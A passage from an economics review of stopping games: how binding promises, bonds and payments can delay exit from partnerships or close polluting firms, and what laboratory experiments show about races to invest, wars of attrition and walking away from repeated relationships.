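Frank gains because he no longer has to hurry. In the race, he left early mainly because Susan might leave before him. Once she can't, he waits until leaving is worthwhile in itself. Susan gives up her even chance of leaving first, but at a profitability of 2 or 3 that chance is worth little compared with the years of cooperation she gets in return.

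Theorem 3 gives conditions under which Susan gains as well. There must be a race to prevent, the revenue of a partner who is left alone must not rise, and profitability must be high enough that Frank is unlikely to leave soon, which in the example means above 23. By the same formulas, she also gains when profitability is below about 4.8. Between these two levels she loses, because Frank leaves soon or at once and she is certain to be the one left behind.

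A promise can leave a partner worse off when the condition on revenue fails. In Xu's other partnership, where the remaining partner's revenue rises by a third, a promise made at a profitability of 1.2 would leave Susan with 2.25 instead of 3.32.

The promise has to be binding because Susan would like to break it if profitability rises to 10, when leaving first is worth 92.16 to her and being left is worth 64.00. Xu suggests that concern for her reputation or the partnership's rules on the order of exit might hold her to it. For example, founders of a startup typically don't leave before its investors.

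### When the leader's plan changes

In *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, Zhang and Zhou (2026) study a leader who announces when to stop and a follower who then responds. In their example, a sponsor funds a developer's project, which finishes at date 2 unless one of them ends it earlier.

| What happens | Sponsor | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer withdraws at date 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sponsor ends the project at date 0 | 3 | 3 |
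| Sponsor ends the project at date 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Both continue to date 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the sponsor promises to continue until date 2, the developer stays, and each gets 4. If the sponsor plans to stop at date 1, the developer withdraws immediately, because withdrawing gives it 3 and staying gives it 2. The sponsor's best fixed plan is therefore to continue to the end. By date 1, however, the developer has already stayed because of the promise and can no longer take the 3, and the sponsor can get 5 by stopping instead of 4 by continuing.

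A developer who foresees this withdraws at date 0 unless the sponsor's promise is binding. The withdrawal ends the project, and each gets 3 instead of 4. The ability to commit leads to the planner's timing here because completing the project gives the largest total payoff.

It would not do so if the sponsor could commit to a lottery that ends the project at date 1 with probability p. The developer expects 4 − 2p from staying, and stays if p is below one half. The sponsor expects 4 + p, so p should be as close to one half as possible without reaching it. The sponsor's payoff then approaches 4.5 while the developer's falls towards 3, so commitment helps the sponsor at the developer's expense and lowers the total from 8 towards 7.5.

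A penalty can make the simple promise credible. If the sponsor had to pay more than 1 for stopping at date 1, it would do better to continue. Requiring it to compensate the developer for the loss of 2 would be more than enough.

### A bond for the growing pot

The players with the growing pot can use the same idea. At date 2, a player gets 9.375 by leaving alone and 7.8125 by waiting for the split at date 3. Suppose each player deposits a bond b before the game starts, and anyone who stops before date 3 forfeits it to a third party.

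If the other player waits, leaving alone at date 2 now pays 9.375 − b. The players can therefore both wait if

9.375 − b ≤ 7.8125, or b ≥ 1.5625.

Leaving earlier is less tempting, so a bond of this size supports the whole of the planner's path.

It does not rule out other equilibria. If one player expects the other to stop at date 2, stopping too pays 6.25 − b and being left behind pays 3.125. Waiting is better only if

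6.25 − b < 3.125, or b > 3.125.

If the bond exceeds 3.125, each player prefers to wait at date 2 whatever the other does. At the earlier dates, both therefore expect 7.8125 from waiting, and the bond outweighs the gain from joining an early stop. So waiting until date 3 is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria with an early exit remain for bonds up to 4.375, but they rely on one player wrongly fearing that the other would stop later.

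In general, the bond required depends on the share s of the pot that a lone stopper takes, the fraction g by which the pot grows each period, and the pot's size P at the last date before the split. For the planner's path to be an equilibrium, the bond must be at least [s − (1 + g)/2]P. For it to be the only equilibrium, the bond must be more than (s − 1/2)P. Growth lowers only the first threshold. If the players could stop until just before the split, growth would hardly lower either threshold, and both would be about 3.9.

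A bond whose size is between the two thresholds can leave both players worse off. With a bond of 1.6, they may still both stop at date 0. Each then gets half the pot but forfeits the bond, ending up with 2.4 instead of the 4 they would get without a bond.

This matters when players have limited liability. Suppose neither player can put up more than 1. A player who leaves alone at date 2 still gets 8.375, so both stop there. By backward induction, both also stop at date 1 and then at date 0, where they get 3 each. Players who can't afford a large enough bond do better without one. A court could instead fine a player who has just taken 9.375, but only if it can still find that player and the money.

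A smaller bond can be enough when leaving is less tempting. In Xu's partnership with the empty threat, leaving alone is worth at most 0.31 more than staying until the joint optimum. A bond of 0.31, forfeited by a partner who leaves while the other stays, is therefore enough to make the planner's timing an equilibrium outcome. The bond would have to exceed 2.14 to remove the race to leave as well, because that is the most a partner can gain by leaving first instead of being left behind.

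The partners could also use a payment to make the empty threat credible. The remaining partner closes the project at a profitability of 0.75, but closing at 0.8 would deter the other from leaving early. A payment of 1.33 on closing would make 0.8 the remaining partner's best threshold. *Expected Supremum Representation of a Class of Single Boundary Stopping Problems* (2017) gives general conditions under which a fixed payment of this kind moves a decision maker's threshold to the one a planner wants. The partners should make the payment due only after an early exit, so that nobody has to pay it if the threat works.

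### Who gets the forfeited money

Whoever receives a forfeited bond gains when a player breaks the agreement. Suppose the third party in the pot game can secretly return part of the money. A player who leaves alone at date 2 loses b − 1.5625 compared with waiting. The third party can refund slightly more than that to make leaving worthwhile, and still keep almost 1.5625. A larger bond doesn't prevent this, because the third party can increase the refund by the same amount. The player left behind bears the loss.

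The players can avoid this by having each forfeited bond go to the other player. The thresholds of 1.5625 and 3.125 stay the same. If both stop together, they exchange bonds, so a bond that is too small no longer leaves them worse off than having none. The player left behind also has a reason to insist on payment. The players can't both gain by agreeing to waive the payment, because waiting until date 3 gives them the largest total payoff.

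The bond can also be too large. If it exceeds 4.6875, a player earns more when the other stops first than from the split at date 3, and so would profit from provoking or faking a breach. A bond between 3.125 and 4.6875 avoids both problems, provided that whoever holds the money can tell who stopped first and has no stake in who it was.

### Paying for a date

A planner often knows less than the players do, but a payment can still delay an early exit. In the earlier workshop example, one partner leaves after five years, while the planner would prefer seven because each year she stays is worth 4 to the other partner. If someone pays her that 4 a year, she stays for seven. This works even if only she knows what the workshop earns her, because the payment adds the other partner's gain to her own, whatever hers is. She could pay a fixed fee in advance to cover the cost of these payments, and it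 would not change when she chooses to leave.

The planner's task is harder if the effect on others also depends on something that only the player can see. Kruse and Strack (2015) consider an agent who privately observes a changing state, such as the profitability of a project, and decides when to stop. The planner sees only the stopping date and can influence the agent only through a payment that depends on it. They assume that a change in the state in one direction always makes waiting more attractive to the agent (a single-crossing condition). Under this condition, the planner can implement any cut-off rule, which tells the agent to stop when the state crosses a given boundary, even if that boundary moves over time.

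The payment changes how attractive it is to wait. If it rises quickly with the date, the agent stays on in worse conditions, and if it falls, the agent leaves in better ones. The planner can therefore choose a payment schedule that makes an agent at the desired boundary indifferent between leaving and waiting at every date, without requiring the agent to report the state.

The companion paper, *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes* (2014), shows that date-based payments can't strictly implement anything else. Suppose a planner wants an owner to close a project when profitability is middling but keep it open when profitability is high or low. If higher profits always make the owner more eager to stay, any payment that leads the owner to close at middling profitability will also lead the owner to close at low profitability. A planner who could see profitability could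 avoid this problem by offsetting the owner's own stake and paying a reward for following the rule.

Private information also creates a conflict between good timing and keeping its cost low. *Optimal selling time with evolving private information* (2021) considers when to sell to a buyer whose valuation changes over time and is known only to the buyer. In one example, the first valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller does best by selling immediately if it is at least 1/2 and otherwise never selling, whatever happens to the valuation later. Buyers with lower first valuations would still pay something, but selling to them would mean charging the others less.

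### Paying a firm to close

The same conflict arises without private information if the planner counts the payment as a loss. In *Exit Incentives for Carbon Emissive Firms*, a firm's output X fluctuates randomly around an upward trend. The firm earns πX a year and never wants to close. Its production causes damage of ℓX^γ a year, where γ is at least 2, so damage eventually outgrows profit. A regulator announces how much it will pay the firm to close at each moment, depending on past output.

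With one firm, the regulator has to pay everything the firm could expect to earn by continuing forever, which is πX/(ρ − μ) if ρ is the discount rate and μ the growth rate of expected output. Closing therefore costs the regulator twice, since society loses the firm's profit and the regulator pays the same amount in compensation. By the model's formula, the regulator closes the firm when output reaches

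[2πK/ℓ]^(1/(γ − 1)),

where K depends on the discount rate and on how output grows and varies. In the first-best case, where the regulator can simply order the firm to close, π replaces 2π. If γ is 2, a regulator who has to pay waits until output is twice as high. With output growing by about 2% in a typical year, that takes another 35 years on average.

This delay arises because the regulator counts the compensation only as a cost. A planner who maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs would also count it as a gain to the firm, so the two would cancel out and closure would happen at the first-best date. If the taxes that fund the payment are themselves costly, closure would fall between the first-best date and the regulator's date.

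When there are several firms, the regulator in the model offers them all the same payment per unit of market share. The firm with the lowest profit per unit leaves first. It receives more than its future profits, because it could have waited for the higher payment that the regulator will later need to offer the others. In the model's application to crude oil, closing a highly concentrated market costs more but takes less time.

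Milliou and Petrakis show that when the planner's objective includes consumers, whether to subsidize or tax the first firm to adopt can depend on whether firms can commit. If firms fix their adoption dates in advance, the first one always adopts too late because it ignores the benefit to consumers, so a subsidy helps. If the firms race and their products are close substitutes, the first one adopts too early, and the regulator should tax it.

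A payment for closure also requires the firm to trust the regulator. Closure is permanent, so the firm has no way to punish a regulator who then fails to pay. The regulator would have to pay at the moment of closure, or place the money beforehand with someone who gains nothing by withholding it.

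## How do people behave in laboratory games with an option to leave?

A bond can keep both players in the pot game only if each works out what the other will do at later dates, and real players may not reason this way. Experimenters have tested several of the theory's games on people, mostly students, who were paid according to their results. Some of these experiments have final exits but give players little history to react to, while others have plenty of history but no final exit.

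### Racing to invest

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) had 72 subjects compete in groups of three for an investment. Its value started at 50, moved randomly with an upward trend, and could vanish at any moment. Each subject had a private cost between 50 and 80. The first to invest received the value minus their cost, and the others got nothing. The subjects also played some rounds without rivals.

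The lowest of the three costs averages 57.5. In one of the two versions of the game, theory predicts that a subject with this cost waits until the value reaches 86 when alone, but invests by the time it reaches 65 when in a group. A planner would let the subject with the lowest cost wait as if alone. By the paper's formulas, the race to invest first cuts the group's expected gain in this case from 5.6 points to at most 3.4.

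The subjects raced about as hard as theory predicts. In groups, they invested at a median value of 66 or 67, depending on the version. When they played alone, the median was about 80 in one version and 87 in the other. But most subjects invested too early even when alone, so rivalry doesn't explain all of their haste.

The subject with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. In theory, subjects with higher costs should settle for smaller profits, but many seemed to aim for the same profit whatever their cost. Anderson and colleagues calculated that this rule loses less than a cent per round. With experience, subjects held out for slightly less profit. In the rounds where the value rose highest, which best show the subjects' plans, the average target started at 7 to 8 points and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round.

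### Waiting for a rival to leave

*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante 2010; final version published in 2013) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of market exit on 190 subjects. The computer paired subjects at random in each of 20 rounds. Each subject earned 100 points a second while both were in the market and 400 when alone, minus a private cost. In half of the sessions, the cost was between 40 and 460 points a second. Subjects could leave at any moment but could not return in that round. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

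In equilibrium, the subject with the higher cost leaves first. By the model's equation, a subject with a cost of 300 should give up after seven or eight seconds, and one with a cost of 200 after about a minute.

The subjects came close to this prediction. In the later rounds that lasted long enough to test it, the subject with the higher cost left first in 76% of pairs and the one with the lower cost in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost subject left first almost every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. It made no difference whether subjects paid the cost while they stayed or earned the same amount by leaving.

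A planner would have had the same subject leave, but immediately. If the costs are 300 and 200, each second of delay costs the pair 500 points, because together they lose 300 points a second while both stay and gain 200 a second once the first has left. The results closely match the theory, so the subjects wasted about as many points as it predicts.

Theory predicted behavior less well in an earlier experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004), in which three players knew each other's payoffs and waited for one of them to volunteer. Oprea and colleagues report that the player who should have volunteered in the subgame-perfect equilibrium did so only 41% of the time. Knowing who should volunteer may not be enough to get that player to do so.

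### Memory without a final exit

In both experiments, strangers played a single round that one exit could end. To find out whether people use history-dependent strategies, we need games that continue after a deviation.

Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, ran eight such games with 350 subjects. Their main game is a prisoner's dilemma with a poor state and a rich one. The game starts in the poor state and moves to the rich state once both players cooperate. It returns to the poor state only if both defect. After each round, the game has a 75% chance of continuing. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with the player's own payoff first.

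| | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this player defects | Both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor state | 100, 100 | 30, 125 | 125, 30 | 60, 60 |
| Rich state | 200, 200 | 130, 280 | 280, 130 | 190, 190 |

In the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, both players cooperate in the poor state and defect in the rich one, so they alternate between the states and earn about 139 on average. They could earn 175 by always cooperating. But a player who defects alone in the rich state gets 280 instead of 200, and the state stays rich. Only a history-dependent strategy, such as a trigger that returns to the Markov equilibrium, can therefore punish the defection.

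Only about a fifth of the subjects' play fitted the Markov equilibrium. Over 60% fitted strategies that, if both players use them, keep both cooperating in the rich state. Most of these were grim triggers and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

Some changes to the game reversed this. When the state changed at random, regardless of what the players did, just under 60% of play fitted the new Markov equilibrium, in which both always defect. Markov play also became more common when a player's choice affected the other only through the future state, reaching about two thirds in one version of that game. Adding small random changes to the payoffs, which increased the number of states from 2 to 22, did not make Markov play more common.

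Vespa and Wilson found that the risk of cooperating predicts much of this variation. In the main game, a player who thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the other will use the trigger strategy does better by using it too. Fewer people cooperated in games where the player needed to be more confident for this to hold.

In Vespa and Wilson (2019), *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, 252 subjects played six games in which the only Markov perfect equilibrium is to defect in both states. They cooperated 62% of the time when their own choices changed the state, 47% when it changed at random and 48% when it never changed. If they had used only that equilibrium, they would have behaved the same way in all six games.

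The experimenters also made defecting in the rich state more tempting. Cooperation fell by 25 percentage points when the state was fixed and by 18 when it was random, but by only 2 when the players' choices affected the state. History-dependent strategies can explain the difference, because full cooperation remained an equilibrium outcome only in the last case. In the other two cases, subjects still cooperated about a quarter of the time in the rich state, although no equilibrium supports cooperation there.

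### Joint experimentation in the laboratory

The search game of Keller and colleagues gives a different result. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) compared groups whose members all had the same risky option, as in the model, with groups in which each member's option was independently good or bad. Members could learn from each other only in the first kind of group.

In the best history-dependent equilibrium of this game, everyone experiments down to the lone player's cutoff. Subjects who followed it would therefore have behaved the same way in both kinds of group, except that they would have learned faster when results were shared.

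With a shared option, subjects experimented less, switched between the options more often and were more likely to leave one person experimenting alone. They also earned more, so they benefited from each other's results. This turn-taking and free-riding broadly match the Markov equilibria. That doesn't prove the subjects ignored the past, since they may well have remembered whose turn it was.

The subjects in this search experiment affected each other only through what they learned, and the players in one of Vespa and Wilson's variations did so only through the future state. In both cases, behaviour was closer to a Markov equilibrium. People may find it harder to organise a punishment when a deviation does them no immediate harm. Vespa and Wilson suggest another explanation for their result, which is that the best outcome in that game required the players to behave differently from each other.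 That can't explain the search experiment, where everyone could have followed the same plan.

### Walking away as a punishment

Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, ran an experiment with 291 subjects in which partners in a repeated relationship could leave for good. In each round, the two partners choose whether to work or shirk, and see only whether their project succeeds. It succeeds 98% of the time if both work, 50% if one does and 10% if neither does. Each partner expects $1.47 a round if both work and $1.15 if both shirk. If only one works, that partner expects $0.75 and the other $1.75. The relationship has an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

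In most sessions, either partner could also end the relationship for good. Both then received a fixed amount in every later round, between $0.75 and $1.35 depending on the session. As in the voluntary partnership games, leaving makes sense as a punishment only if it pays at least the $1.15 that mutual shirking pays.

The option to leave made people more cooperative at first. In the first round of a relationship, 63% of subjects worked when they had the option and 49% when they did not. The payoff from leaving had no clear effect on how often they worked while the relationship lasted, but it affected how they punished. After working on a project that failed, subjects left 4% of the time if leaving paid $0.95 or less, and 27% of the time if it paid $1.05 or more.

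People began to leave when leaving paid about $1.00, a lower amount than theory predicts. Wilson and Wu point out that a partner who shirks gets at least $1.00 even if the project fails, so leaving for $0.95 is always worse than staying and shirking. But a cautious person might prefer a certain $1.05 to an uncertain $1.15.

Their partners did not work more in response, so pairs were worse off when leaving paid $1.05, achieving about 24% of what they could have gained by working together, compared with 47% when leaving paid $0.95 or less. When leaving paid $1.35, someone would leave in the first round in every equilibrium, yet 53% of subjects began by working.

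These results give some support to the view that people don't carry out empty threats. Few subjects ended a relationship when doing so clearly cost them money. But the loss was at least 20 cents a round on average, much larger relative to the stakes than the loss that would have made the threat in Xu's partnership effective. People might still accept a very small loss to punish someone who has left them.

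### Who gets more after a break-up

Wilson and Wu also ran sessions in which the two partners received different amounts after a break-up. The table shows what subjects did in the last ten relationships of each session.

| Who gets more | Payoffs per round after a break-up | Worked in the first round | Relationship still active, rounds 2 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $1.25 each | 57% | 70% |
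| The one who leaves | $1.25 for the leaver, $0.75 for the other | 9% | 1% |
| The one who is left | $1.25 for the leaver, $1.35 for the other | 48% | 76% |
| The one who worked more | $1.25 for that partner, $0.75 for the other | 89% | 94% |

When the leaver got more, 89% of subjects left at the first opportunity. If both left at once, one of them got the larger amount at random, so each could expect $1.00, less than they would have earned by both staying and shirking forever.

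The subjects ended up in an equilibrium in which each partner leaves because the other is about to, but cooperation was also an equilibrium outcome. Suppose both partners work until the project first fails and then both leave. Under Wilson and Wu's payoffs, this plan is worth $1.44 a round to each. A partner who left before a failure would get $1.25, and one who shirked for a round would get $1.32 on average, so neither would gain by deviating.

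Giving more to the partner who had worked more had the opposite effect. The computer had a record of what each partner had done, although the partners themselves did not know, so a shirker could lose money even after leaving. This resembles a forfeited bond, except that the payment depends on what happened before the exit and not on who left. Shirkers stood to lose more, and subjects who had worked could leave without losing as much. Those who had worked seldom had to leave, because three quarters of choices were still cooperative in the fifth round.

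### Making it harder to leave

Fear of being left also seems to drive early exits when the payoffs reward the first leaver less directly. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) studied pairs who contributed to a joint project with uncertain results and could leave it. The experimenters varied the barriers to leaving, and pairs did better overall when the barriers were high. When the barriers were low, too many people left, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave and did not want to be left alone.

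*Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* compared pairs who had to stay together with pairs who could separate and find new partners. The subjects decided how much stock to order before they knew the demand. Those who had to stay together earned more on average, even though they could not leave a bad partner. A commitment to stay can therefore help people who would otherwise leave for fear of being left, as Susan's promise does in Xu's model.

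### A direct test

None of these experiments directly tests whether people can keep to a jointly optimal exit date when the first exit ends the game. Anderson and colleagues came closest, but their subjects had private costs and could not agree on a date. The experimenters also compared the subjects' choices with the equilibrium rather than with the planner's timing.

People may wait longer than theory predicts, as they do in centipede games, which Oprea and colleagues mention as an example of theory failing. In these games, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once, but subjects usually let the pot grow for a while.

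The game with the slowly growing pot would make a good test, especially if the bond is large enough to make waiting an equilibrium but too small to make it the only one. Both waiting for the split and stopping at once are then equilibria, so only an experiment could show whether people trust each other to wait. The rush to leave in Wilson and Wu's experiment suggests that many would not.
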